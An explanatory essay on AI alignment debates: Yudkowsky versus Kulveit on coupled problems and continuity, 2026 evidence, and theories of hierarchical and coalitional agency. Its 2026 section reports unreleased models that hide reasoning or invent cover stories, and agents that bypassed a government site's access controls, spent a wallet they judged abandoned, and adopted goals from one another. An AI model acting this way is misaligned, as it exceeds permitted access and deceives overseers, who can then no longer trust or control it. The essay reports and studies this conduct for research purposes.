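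A rating that merely persists is not an agent by Dennett's test, just as the lectern is not. The case for calling the rating an agent would be stronger if attempts to abolish it met with lobbying in one country and a boycott in another, and if assuming that it was trying to survive predicted these responses better than studying the firms separately did. In 2022 the group had no observed case of a moloch, so molochs were only a research question.

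### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, replied under the announcement that this was "a simply bad paradigm". In his view, the boundary between AI developers and one powerful AI is different in kind from the others, and far harder and more lethal. He thinks a failure there would kill everyone, after which the other boundaries would not matter, and that nobody has a reasonable plan for preventing it or is on course to find one.

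Yudkowsky agrees that the other problems are real. He says that a single employee could sell a lab's code to China, with fatal results for the world, and that governments have no idea what is going on. But he argues that guarding secrets and persuading ministers take almost none of the skills needed to build a very intelligent machine that doesn't kill its makers, so getting good at them doesn't help anyone build one.

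Yudkowsky therefore argues that a diagram showing all these boundaries side by side does harm. It lets people work on something that looks less hopeless, such as cooperation inside a lab or papers on governance, and believe they are contributing to the technical problem. He says those who understand how hard that problem is tend to stay quiet because they have nothing to propose, so most of the eager people who remain don't understand it. He doesn't object to governance work itself, but wants the people who do it to admit that it cannot succeed without a technical solution that nobody has.

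Problems that require different skills can still be coupled, so the argument about skills doesn't refute the claim about coupling. Surgeons and hospital accountants share little expertise, yet a budget cut can kill a patient. Similarly, a race between two companies can use up the time needed to solve the technical problem, even if studying races would never solve it. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, though, the other boundaries matter mainly through their effect on the deadly one. Persuasive AI would then deserve attention for its effect on AI regulation, and much less for its other effects on politics.

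Another commenter defended the group on different grounds, writing that the boundaries were mainly a way of asking what success would be, rather than a way of talking about governance. According to this commenter, people who study only developers and one AI often mean little more by "aligned" than that humanity doesn't lose right away. Humanity could meet that standard, and its preferences could then change step by step, with people endorsing every step, until they reached something we would now find repugnant.

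### Kulveit's case for continuity

Kulveit tried to identify the intuition behind the disagreement instead of answering each point. On Kulveit's reading, Yudkowsky expects sharp breaks, while Kulveit expects AI to change mostly continuously.

Kulveit's *Continuity assumptions* (2022) explains the difference with two drawings of a cliff. One is a true step, with nothing between the bottom and the top. The other looks the same from a distance but is a very steep slope, so there are points partway up. If AI development resembles the slope, there will be systems between the categories that pessimists use:

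| Before the cliff | Partway up | After the cliff |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak to kill everyone or to help with alignment | Somewhat superhuman in one field, but still bad at plans for killing everyone | Able to help with alignment, but lethal by default |
| No general reasoning | General reasoning within tight limits | Reasoning that extends far beyond the training data |
| Perhaps misaligned, but not competently deceptive | Deceptive, but bad at it | Deceptive in ways that people can't detect |

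The systems in the middle column would give developers more than one attempt at alignment. They could test a model for deception throughout its training and slow down when it began trying to deceive, since its skill at deception would improve gradually. They could also align a system about as capable as themselves and use it to help align its successor.

Kulveit concludes that the world will become strange before the decisive period, so plans that assume slightly modified versions of today's politics will fail. He also concludes that usually nobody will gain a decisive lead. He takes Yudkowsky's best case to be that one team builds an aligned AI, which becomes powerful enough to stop everyone else from building another. Kulveit calls this an implausible and dangerous way to solve politics.

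These conclusions connect continuity with coupling. If AI improves gradually, companies and states will use it for much of their thinking before the most dangerous systems exist, and AI systems will do a lot of the alignment research. The rest of society will want to influence how they do that research. One critic in the thread didn't see why continuity mattered to Yudkowsky's objection. Kulveit replied by asking whether it makes no difference to the technical problem if 300 or 30,000 people work on it. If it does, the politics that determine the number matter too. This is probably the best argument for coupling in the exchange, and it requires only modest continuity.

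Kulveit doesn't claim that continuity makes AI safe. Even if developers aligned each individual system almost perfectly, people could still end up powerless, a danger later writers call gradual disempowerment.

### Several assumptions under one name

A change can be continuous in the strict mathematical sense and still be arbitrarily fast. The curve 1/(1 + e^(−kt)) rises continuously from near 0 to near 1 for any positive k, and takes about 4.4/k to get from 10 to 90 percent. If k is 4.4 per year, that rise takes a year and monthly tests will catch it about a dozen times, but if k is 4.4 per day, it takes a day and monthly tests will almost certainly miss it. A commenter on *Continuity assumptions* suggested a limit on the slope instead, which mathematicians call Lipschitz continuity. That is closer to what Kulveit needs, because oversight works only if things change slowly compared with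 how fast the overseers react.

A commenter on the announcement objected that Kulveit had put at least three assumptions under one label:

- Models that behave very differently are far apart, so a small change to a good model won't produce a terrible one.
- Takeoff, the period in which AI becomes vastly more capable, will be slow.
- Developers can build models that are too weak to threaten humanity's survival but strong enough to help sufficiently with alignment.

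The commenter saw no reason why these should all be true or all be false. Kulveit concedes in *Continuity assumptions* that someone could accept continuity in some respects and not others, but finds that the assumptions are strongly correlated in practice. If this means that the same people tend to hold all of them, the correlation is a fact about researchers and only weak evidence about AI.

The third assumption also depends on which abilities models gain first. If models become useful for alignment research before they become dangerous, a gradual rise gives developers time to use them. If they become dangerous first, a gradual rise means a long period in which they are dangerous but not yet much help.

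### The assumptions in 2026

Evidence has counted against the assumption about distance between models. The insecure-code finding that Kolt and colleagues cite suggests that a fairly small change to a model can have wide effects, which favors Yudkowsky's view.

The most striking new evidence on the speed of takeoff is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Cotra and Denain analyzed the record for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

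The curve gets steeper but doesn't jump, which is what Kulveit would expect. The steeper slope favors Yudkowsky, because it leaves less time to react. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the curve steepened because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. This would fit Kulveit's remark that many apparent jumps turn out not to be jumps on closer inspection. Some jumps also shrink when the horizontal axis shows the effort spent on learning instead of the date, according to *Continuity assumptions*, but regulators have to work by the date.

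The bend may also be the start of faster progress. AI now does part of the research that improves AI, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating even with fixed computing power. Davidson considers the recent evidence moderate support for this. Such acceleration could be continuous and still leave little of the slow takeoff that Kulveit's strategy relies on.

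Loss is an imperfect guide to what models can do. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. The blogger thezvi (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that other measures sped up earlier, around the arrival of reasoning models, and that one index didn't speed up at all. Yudkowsky, in a comment on OpenAI's graph that thezvi quotes, said nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This is a serious difficulty for Kulveit, because a smooth curve gives developers little warning if they don't know which abilities come next.

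The claim that nobody gains a decisive lead has held up so far. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist compared scores on an index of AI capabilities and found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that each company overtook the other after speeding up. But when progress is faster, a lead of the same length means a larger gap in capabilities. A six-month lead amounted to 0.011 of loss at the old rate and amounts to 0.078 at the new one.

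A company's lead may also be invisible to outsiders. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Two such companies are better for Kulveit's balance of power than one, but the rest of the world can't easily fight back against systems it hasn't seen, or become "strange" in response to them.

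The same sources describe the internal models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and report that researchers have no technical solution. This supports Yudkowsky's view of which boundary is hardest. Yet the models also fit Kulveit's middle column. They are extremely capable in at least one field, since an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Their developers have also noticed the danger and are debating whether to release them or even to train successors. Whether such models can help enough with alignment is still unknown. Some reportedly hide their reasoning or invent cover stories, which is a bad sign because a developer would have to trust their research.

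Some of the fears Mills reports also concern the boundary between employees and their company. Staff worry that executives will choose profit over safety. Commercial pressure would then determine how long the technical work could take, which is the kind of coupling the Prague group predicted.

OpenAI's published cases of misbehaving agents are the most detailed evidence about the boundary between a developer and an AI. There were 19 by mid-October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet online, questioned whether it had permission to use it, decided that the money was "effectively abandoned", and paid for something with it.

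In both cases, a single agent did something its developer didn't want, and explaining it doesn't require a market or a crowd of agents. This supports Yudkowsky's focus on the individual agent. The cases also support Kulveit's view on continuity, since the agents were misaligned, left written evidence of it and did limited damage. But Kulveit's strategy depends on developers noticing warning signs in time to slow down. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later.

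Even these cases cross more than one boundary. The hospital data belonged to a government, so a failure between OpenAI and its model also involved a state. The automated grader didn't consistently mark the agent's behavior as wrong, and a grader that misses cheating can reward it and make it more likely.

Politics has also moved in Kulveit's direction. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that seeking major governments' support was either ignorant of political reality or mere moralizing. By November 2026, according to thezvi's post, AI labs had agreed under a White House accord to establish safety standards, and OpenAI was proposing common limits on how far companies may push their models before they can monitor them properly. Yudkowsky could still answer that a limit only provides more time, which is wasted if nobody solves the technical problem.

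A few of the incidents involve interaction between agents. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* lists communication across separate environments among the problems OpenAI disclosed in September. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes OpenAI's review of a serious incident in July, which lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of four contributing patterns. This finding is the clearest support for the Prague group in the 2026 record, because a developer who tested each agent alone could miss a goal that the agent would only pick up from the others.

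## Hierarchical agency: the search for a mathematics of agents made of agents

If AI agents can pick up goals from one another, a group of them may come to pursue a goal of its own. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that advanced agents could form coherent "Group Agents", such as fully automated corporations, whose aims differ from those of their members. The Prague group has wanted a mathematical theory of such cases since 2022. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) calls the lack of one a critical gap in AI safety.

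*Hierarchical agency* is any situation in which it is useful to describe both a whole and its parts as agents. The whole is a *superagent* and the parts are its *subagents*. A corporation and its departments are an example, and so are a department and its employees.

### Vertical game theory

Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two companies or two countries. It gave exact meanings to words like "threat" and "cooperation". The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group calls existing game theory "horizontal" and wants a "vertical" counterpart for the relation between a whole and its parts.

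Kulveit's main example is a cult. Its members gradually lose some agency while the cult gains some, and this is hard to describe with utility functions because the members approve of what they are doing. Suppose a recruit values an evening with family at 8 and an evening of preaching at 2. After a year in the cult, the values are 1 and 9. The member now preaches every evening and gets 9, more than the best evening was worth before. If we can compare the two scales at all, the cult has made its member better off by this measure.

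Agency can also move too far in the other direction. Kulveit told Filan that cancer is a failure of this kind, in which one part of the body breaks its contract with the rest. By contrast, a family that works well has some agency as a whole, and its members can do more because they belong to it. Conflicts can also be vertical, as when a team and its company compete for the loyalty of the same employees.

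Kulveit has three requirements for a theory that could describe all this:

- The objects at every level have the same type, which makes the theory scale-free. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent and can't join a larger group as a member.
- The theory can express real situations, including conflicts between levels and a superagent that gains agency at its parts' expense.
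- The objects have something like beliefs and goals, and the goals can concern other levels. It should be possible to write down that a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal.

Ngo prefers the word "coalitional" to "hierarchical", since a theory with three layers that do three different things is hierarchical without being scale-free.

### Where existing theories stop

Social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways to combine preferences, covers only the upward direction, from individual preferences to a collective decision. The individuals are the only real agents in it, so it has no natural way to express what the group wants from them. Mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result, has a similar problem. An auction shapes what bidders do, but it is a set of rules rather than an agent like them.

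Even the question of who performed an action has no settled formal answer. *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025) describes two families of logics. In the first, if a group brings something about, so does every larger group that contains it. If two burglars empty a safe, the theft therefore also counts as an act of their whole town. In the second, no larger group containing the burglars brings the theft about, so it doesn't count as an act of the larger gang that planned it.

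Markets are better because influence runs both ways. Traders set the price, and the price changes what traders do. Some alignment researchers have modeled a single mind as an auction, in which many simple traders bid to control the next action and receive the reward it earns. Kulveit likes this work but finds it too narrow. Members of a real organization also advise each other and make side deals, and a few such deals can change how a market behaves. Parts with little computing power may also lose every auction. Filan pointed out that one such model gives all its traders regular cash so that each can eventually bid again, which suggests its designers had to solve this problem.

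Another candidate is Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's method for dividing the world into an agent and its environment in different ways. Kulveit complains that its objects can act but have no goals.

Kulveit is more hopeful about active inference because it represents nearly everything as a belief. A corporation's goal and an employee's goal would both be firmly held predictions, so they would have the same type. Different levels could hold different beliefs, and influence could run in both directions. Suppose a corporation firmly predicts that 90 percent of its staff will stay this year, but only 70 percent plan to. It can make the prediction true by raising pay or by making it harder to leave. The mathematics of prediction alone doesn't distinguish the two, but a theory of the cult would have to. Kulveit regards active inference as a starting point and the whole project as "a bit of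 a moonshot".

### Aligning an AI with a divided person

The same gap appears inside a single user. *The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) returns to the Prague group's toy model of a person made of parts and works out what "do what this person wants" could mean in that model.

Suppose a person's parts are Ambition, Thrift and Sociability, and each scores three weekend plans. They agree on what each plan would involve and disagree only about how good it would be.

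| Plan | Ambition | Thrift | Sociability | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work both days | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Take a trip with friends | 2 | 1 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| Work on Saturday, see friends on Sunday | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 |

If the parts vote, working both days beats either alternative by two to one. If the AI adds up the scores, the trip wins. If it multiplies them, as one standard theory of bargaining recommends, the mixed plan wins. Requiring that no part could gain without another losing rules out none of the three plans. An AI could therefore recommend any of them and be aligned with this person in some sense.

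Kulveit and Hadshar give an example of what can go wrong under each reading. An AI that follows the outcome of the person's own decision process might respond to a request for help being more productive at work by trying to make the person care less about friends, family and art. An AI that serves the parts directly might replace that decision process with a better one. If asked to book a holiday for a couple, it might simulate years of its user's inner debate, conclude that the user really wants to break up, and book somewhere horrible to hasten the breakup. A third kind of AI learns the whole system and then gives every part more computing power, but the result could depend on which values are easy to compute.

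The table also shows how the pressure toward consistency that the Prague group warned about could arise. An AI that tries to maximize the total score can reach at most 13 for this person, but if it could teach Sociability to enjoy work as much as the other parts do, working both days would score 18. An AI that follows the vote would also have a reason to change Sociability if its plans depend on a stable instruction. Suppose each part that favors work has a 10 percent chance of changing its mind before Saturday. While Sociability opposes work, one change of mind is enough to end the majority, and the chance of that is 19 percent. If Sociability also favored work, two parts would have to change their minds, and the chance would fall to about 3 percent.

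A theorem by Andrew Critch addresses parts that hold different beliefs. It concerns a machine that serves several players and whose policy can't be changed to help one player without hurting another, as judged by each player's own expectations. Over time, such a machine must give priority to the player whose beliefs best predict what it observes. In effect, it multiplies each player's weight by the probability that the player gave to each observation. If two players start with equal weight, and one gives each observation probability 0.8 while the other gives it 0.5, then after ten observations the first has about 110 times the weight of the second. Kulveit and Hadshar find this "somewhat cruel", because a part could lose its influence merely for being bad at forecasting. Parts whose values are easy to compute would also have an advantage, because they would have more resources left for forecasting.

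Kulveit and Hadshar apply the model to Sydney, the code name of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Most people took this as plain misalignment, though it gave the reporter a great story, which was presumably one of the things he wanted. Microsoft wanted a helpful, engaging chatbot and good publicity. Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that almost any behavior is aligned with something when nobody specifies how an AI should handle conflicting wishes, though they don't claim that Sydney was well aligned.

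One commenter was untroubled by this and argued that a person's values could settle into many stable forms, plenty of them good, so we only need a reasoning process we trust. Kulveit replied that he would expect humans who deliberated for thousands of years to reach a reasonable result, but that he wouldn't trust a series of increasingly powerful language models that deliberated for as long and decided how to train their successors. Another commenter suggested that an AI should just do what people say and avoid damage. But almost any action risks some damage, so an AI that strictly avoided it might do nothing.

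Much of this disagreement is about whether a compromise survives when the parties get smarter. Kulveit told Filan that researchers could study this with board games. They could take a position that is even for two players of a certain strength, make both players stronger, and see whether it is still even.

### When two players have no shared intention

A reviewer of Kulveit's dialogue on LessWrong was not fully convinced that hierarchy is the right frame, but agreed that someone should work out when a system of agents counts as a single agent. The reviewer proposed a small model in which a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and utilities makes it better than every alternative. The beliefs may include that the state of the world depends on the choice.

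The reviewer's example is matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Each player can also choose by flipping the coin. Suppose both flip.

The first player's flip shows intent because this player could want a match and believe that the opponent predicts every deliberate choice and does the opposite. Choosing heads or tails would then never produce a match, while flipping would produce a match half the time. The second player's flip also shows intent, since that player could want a mismatch and hold a similar belief.

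The pair as a whole chooses both moves, so it has no opponent's move to form beliefs about. If both players flip, the four possible outcomes are equally likely, and the value of flipping is the average of their utilities. If the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 1 and 0 to the pair, flipping is worth 2, while choosing the best outcome directly is worth 4. Flipping can at most tie with the best outcome, which happens when all four are worth the same. No utilities make flipping the single best choice, so the pair has no collective intent, even though each player has intent individually. If both had deliberately chosen heads, the pair would have passed the test.

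The result depends on the player's unusual belief that the opponent's move varies with the player's own. A player who instead thinks the opponent shows heads with a fixed probability q can match with probability q by showing heads or 1 − q by showing tails. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so flipping is never the single best choice.

The test is better at ruling out collective intent than at detecting it. Two strangers who both happen to choose heads would pass, although nothing connects them. The reviewer calls the model "extremely simplistic" and thinks a full theory would first need a better account of single agents. But even a partial answer could be useful, because alignment researchers might not need to worry about a person's conflicting parts if the person still passes as one agent.

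### Cells, bodies and layers

Biology has the clearest examples of agents inside agents. The biologist Michael Levin compares agents by their "cognitive light cone", the size of the largest goal a system can pursue. According to *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), a bacterium's cone covers the local concentration of sugar, while a human can store sugar for a cake or work to stabilize food prices over the next century. Cells that share electrical signals can have larger goals than a single cell, such as the shape of a whole organ. When a salamander loses a leg, its cells build a new one and stop when the leg is complete. This is much easier to predict from the goal than from the chemistry of each cell, so the tissue does fairly well on Dennett's test.

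These examples don't yet amount to a theory. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (2024), which Levin co-wrote, concedes that no mature science can predict what goals such systems will have or how well they will pursue them. It is also unclear how literally to take the claim that the parts are agents. *Notes on Compositional Agency* interprets Levin as saying that agency comes in degrees, and that each system consists of parts with slightly less of it. The same notes report a stricter suggestion from Ngo, that a part is a subagent only if it responds strategically to its place in the wider world, which a salamander's cells probably don't do.

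The notes conjecture that human groups of more than about a thousand people communicate too poorly to share complex values, so they fall back on the simplest goal all members can recognize, the group's survival. The evidence is a handful of cases, such as communist states that turned to nationalism. Even if the conjecture is right about humans, it may not apply to groups of AI agents, which *From AGI to ASI* expects to exchange information at very high speed.

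The most formal result from this direction is about adaptation. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett (2024) studies systems built in layers, such as cells, organs and organisms, or a processor and the software that runs on it. In this theory, a policy is a constraint on what a layer does, and its weakness is the number of more specific commitments it still allows. For example, "travel north" is weaker than "take the 9:15 train north". Whatever a layer's policy leaves open becomes the vocabulary of the layer above.

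Bennett's Law of the Stack limits how much freedom the upper layer can have. If the lower policy leaves n possibilities open, a policy in the layer above can leave at most 2ⁿ open. Each possibility below supplies at most one term to the vocabulary above, so the upper layer has at most n terms. Every statement in that layer is a combination of these terms, so there are at most 2ⁿ statements for a policy to leave open. With n = 10, for example, the limit is 1,024.

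Bennett measures adaptability by weakness and concludes that fixed lower layers limit how well the layers above them can adapt. Organs and organisms can adapt better because their cells also adapt. In computers, engineers fix the processor's instructions and leave only the software to adapt. Bennett compares today's AI to an inflexible bureaucracy that adapts only from the top. The claim is about how much data and energy a system needs to learn, and Bennett doesn't extend it to every possible AI.

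The theorem gives weaker support to this conclusion than Bennett suggests. It sets a limit that rises very fast, to over a trillion with only 40 possibilities in the lower layer. A system far below its limit can become more adaptable without any change to the lower layer, so Bennett's statement that any gain in the higher layer requires a weaker policy in the lower one is true only of systems at the limit. Bennett doesn't show that current AI is near it. In earlier experiments, learners that preferred weak policies did 110 to 500 percent better than learners that preferred simple ones, but this is evidence about how to choose a policy and doesn't show that lower layers need to adapt.

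Bennett also describes how a collective can break up. Suppose a company has three departments, each able to work with only some of five plans. The first accepts A, B or C, the second B, C or D, and the third C or E. All three accept C, so the company can act as one. If headquarters then forbids the first department to use C, no plan suits all three, but the first two can still agree on B without the third. Bennett compares this to cancer, in which cells stop serving the body and pursue their own narrower goals. He attributes the breakup to constraints that made the contract between cell and body impossible to keep, whereas Kulveit's version of the analogy faults the cell for breaking it.

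Bennett recommends removing every constraint that an AI system doesn't need. This conflicts with the usual instinct in AI safety to add rules, as in the calendar agent whose software blocks forbidden tool calls. The conflict is limited, because Bennett exempts constraints that the design goal requires, and privacy could be part of the goal. The idea that too much control makes a collective split is more interesting for alignment, but so far it rests on an analogy and a definition. Researchers could test it by giving teams of AI agents increasingly strict central rules and recording when some of the agents abandon the shared task.

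### Objections

Some critics doubt that minds have agent-like parts. One commenter on Kulveit's dialogue wrote that computer scientists like this picture much more than neuroscientists do, and that it isn't very useful. The commenter expects AI agents built on language models to have separate components with different abilities, but doubts that modeling those components as agents will work well. Kulveit thinks modeling the first general AI as a composite will be about as easy as modeling a human mind that way, but this won't persuade anyone who rejects the composite model of the mind.

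It is hard to settle whether a system is one agent or several. A commenter on the Prague group's 2022 announcement noted that a three-layer neural network trained by reinforcement learning can count as one agent or as three agents that pass messages to each other, though the training is exactly the same either way. The commenter suggested that the layers would develop different values if each specialized in one rewarded task. But real networks rarely divide this neatly, and Kulveit agrees that the boundaries between agent-like parts are fluid. Anyone who claims to have found a subagent therefore needs to show that their way of dividing the network predicts something that other divisions don't.

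Another commenter asked whether only the agents at the top matter. That is a fair question about a chain of command, such as one AI model giving orders to several helpers, but Kulveit's hierarchy consists of parts and wholes, and the whole may be much weaker than its parts. His example is a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has a little agency of its own but not much power over its members. The person choosing a weekend plan also has no top part to align with.

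A more practical objection is that economists already study this. A commenter on the announcement pointed to organizational economics, which has a great deal of game theory about firms and their employees, managers and contractors. In a typical problem, hard work feels like a loss of $10 to an employee and raises a project's chance of success from 50 to 75 percent. A bonus for success then has to be at least $40, because an extra 25 percent chance of getting $40 is worth $10. This is a theory of vertical relations, but it usually takes the employee's preferences as given. A company could also make its staff so loyal that hard work feels like a loss of only $4, and a $16 bonus would then be enough. Kulveit wants to describe that second strategy and say when it is exploitative. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that economists and lawyers developed their theories of agency for humans, so the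 theories may not transfer well to AI. The Prague group accepts that economics, sociology and biology have partial answers, and the commenter accepts that the economics is unfinished.

Looking for one formal theory may also be a mistake. Researchers usually understand economies and minds by combining many tools, and one critic worries that the culture of AI alignment encourages too much faith in mathematics. Kulveit answers that an exact specification holds up better than a verbal one as a system becomes more intelligent. Developers could train a model to reduce a precise measure of surprise, or tell it in English to make what it reads "less surprising". With enough training, a model given the English instruction might drift toward a strange interpretation of the phrase. Kulveit expects verbal instructions about how values may change to have the same weakness.

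A research program on the "phylogeny of agents" instead maps how different fields came to recognize agents. Its example is a company run entirely by AI. An economist might find that the company obeys the law and responds properly to prices, while a biologist might find it too fragile to survive a shock. The goal is to learn which of these views can be combined. This could prevent some confusion between fields, but a map of theories is useful for alignment only if it improves predictions about the company.

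### What researchers have proved since 2022

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) comes closest to providing a general test for superagents. It compares a detailed model of a group with a simpler one in which a single decision-maker replaces the group. The group counts as one agent if both models give the same results, even after someone intervenes to change how the members behave, and if the single decision-maker responds rationally to some utility function. The decision-maker's behavior must also change in at least some circumstances. Otherwise anything would qualify, including Dennett's lectern, because any behavior is rational for an agent that is indifferent to every outcome.

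They use the test to prove that two programs can have a goal that neither has alone. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. If two actions bring rewards of 3 and 7, the critic learns to predict 3 and 7, and the actor picks the second. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately and the actor's only goal is to get a high prediction, yet together they maximize reward. This matters for safety because the pair has an incentive to manipulate its surroundings, which an analysis of each program alone would miss. The proof covers a system that makes a single decision, with an actor and a critic that each do their job perfectly.

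Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is not an agent in any interesting sense if none of its members ever changes its strategy in response to changes elsewhere. The proof assumes that the simple model preserves everything the group observes. Developers would like guarantees of this kind, but it is unclear how often this one applies, because a language model with fixed weights can still adjust to what other agents write. Whether that counts as a change of strategy depends on how the researcher models the group.

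Their simulation treats agency as a matter of degree. It has five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who benefit from their own country's pollution and suffer from global pollution. Each country votes on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution levels would stay the same.

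| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves: citizens report how much they value each level, and charges make honesty pay | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median: the middle preference wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator: one citizen, drawn by lot, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the first two rules, a country behaves much like a single agent with stable preferences. Under the third, treating it as a single agent works worse than assuming that nothing changes. The success under the median rule is more informative than the success under the first rule, because the researchers already knew that one of their simplifying assumptions held for the first. The results support Kulveit and Hadshar's view that a group's decision rule matters as much as its members' wishes.

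This work meets two of Kulveit's requirements, since the countries and their citizens are both decision-makers with utility functions. But it is less expressive than he wants, because the simulated countries care about pollution and have no goals concerning their own citizens. A country in the simulation could not, for example, want its people to be more patriotic. Other theorems are about dividing one agent into many. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that an agent's beliefs can always be written as a combination of the beliefs of any number of distinct subagents.

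More broadly, Kulveit hopes for a concept as simple and useful as equilibrium is in game theory, and eventually for a mathematical definition of kindness between a whole and its parts. Some people run what he calls an internal dictatorship, in which one part suppresses the others, while he tries to have his own desires "trust the whole". Nobody has yet written the definition, which would have to distinguish suppression from ordinary growth, since adults also give up childhood wishes and are often glad they did. In the weekend example, it would have to specify when an AI may help Sociability to change and when it is just getting rid of a part that votes the wrong way.

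## Coalitional agency: an agent as a bargain among its parts

Kulveit hopes to define a healthy relation between a whole and its parts, while Richard Ngo asks which arrangements the parts themselves would agree to. Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work on alignment at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI, proposed a theory of *coalitional agency* in March 2025, though he called the ideas half-formed. The theory treats an agent as a coalition of subagents that both cooperate and compete, and most of those subagents as smaller coalitions.

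Ngo thinks the two best existing theories of agency are each incomplete. Expected utility theory handles one-off choices from a fixed list well, but it treats beliefs and goals as separate. Real agents express both in the same concepts, so learning a new concept can change both at once. Active inference explains how beliefs and goals develop, but as far as he can tell it doesn't explain how the goals inside one agent compete. He thinks they compete, because the main obstacle to a goal is often another goal, and a goal that can learn from experience will find ways to win.

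### Two maximizers and a cake

Suppose several expected utility maximizers merge into one. The standard account of the result is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, that the merged agent is also an expected utility maximizer, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever all the members are. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs, apart from a constant that affects no choices:

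U(group) = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

Ngo's example is a cake that Alice and Bob have to share. Each cares only about their own share, and twice as much cake is twice as good. If Alice gets a share x and her weight is w, the merged agent maximizes

w·x + (1 − w)·(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)·x

When w is above one half, this total rises with x, so Alice gets the whole cake even if her weight is only 0.51. When w is below one half, Bob gets it all. When w is exactly one half, the total is 0.5 for every x, so all splits are equally good. Ngo objects that even a tiny incentive could then decide the split. For example, if a baker promised one extra crumb on the condition that Alice got everything, Bob would get nothing.

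Tossing a coin for the cake would be fairer, but an expected utility maximizer can't prefer the toss to both possible results, because the value of the toss is the average of their values. The loser would also have a strong reason to back out.

The independence axiom rules out a preference for the toss. If an agent is indifferent between two options, the axiom requires it to stay indifferent when each is mixed with the same third option at the same odds. Suppose the merged agent is indifferent between giving the cake to Alice and giving it to Bob. Mixing each option at even odds with giving the cake to Bob turns the first into a coin toss and leaves the second unchanged, so the agent must value the toss and giving Bob the cake equally. Scott Garrabrant rejects the axiom because he thinks rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness through earlier agreements. One way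 to do so is to multiply the members' expected utilities instead of adding them. Giving either person the whole cake then scores 1 × 0 = 0, while the toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5 and scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A commenter objected that people who value cake in this linear way would accept a gamble. Suppose Alice and Bob have $12 to spend. One will need $2 cakes and the other $3 cakes, and each is equally likely to be the one who needs the cheaper cakes. If they split the money, each gets three cakes or two, which averages 2.5. If they spend it all on whoever needs the cheaper cakes, each gets six cakes or none, which averages 3, so both should prefer this deal. Also, if more cake brings diminishing returns, a weighted sum does divide the cake. For example, when satisfaction grows with the square root of the share, a weight of 0.6 gives Alice about 69 percent.

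Ngo accepted this, but replied that such deals fail once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Both sides have reasons to lie about their costs beforehand, and whoever learns that they will get no cake has a reason to quit. A friend of Alice's could also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would draw Bob's money toward feeding Alice. In expected utility theory these are messy details, but Ngo takes them as a sign that the theory is missing something. After this exchange, the argument depends on how far the members can trust each other, and the cake is mostly an illustration.

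### Procedures that reward honesty

A merged agent can add up its members' utilities only if it knows them, and usually the only way to find out is to ask. Suppose Alice values a holiday by the sea at 6 and one in the mountains at 4, while Bob values them at 3 and 8. If both answer honestly, the totals are 9 for the sea and 12 for the mountains. If Alice claims 10 and 0 instead, the totals are 13 and 8, and they go to the sea. Bob can exaggerate too, and then neither person's numbers are a reliable guide to what they value.

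Ngo concludes that agents who can't guarantee each other's honesty will want an *incentive-compatible* procedure, one in which each participant does best by following it honestly. His favorite example is "I cut, you choose". If Alice cuts the cake, she has a reason to make the pieces equal, because Bob will take the better one.

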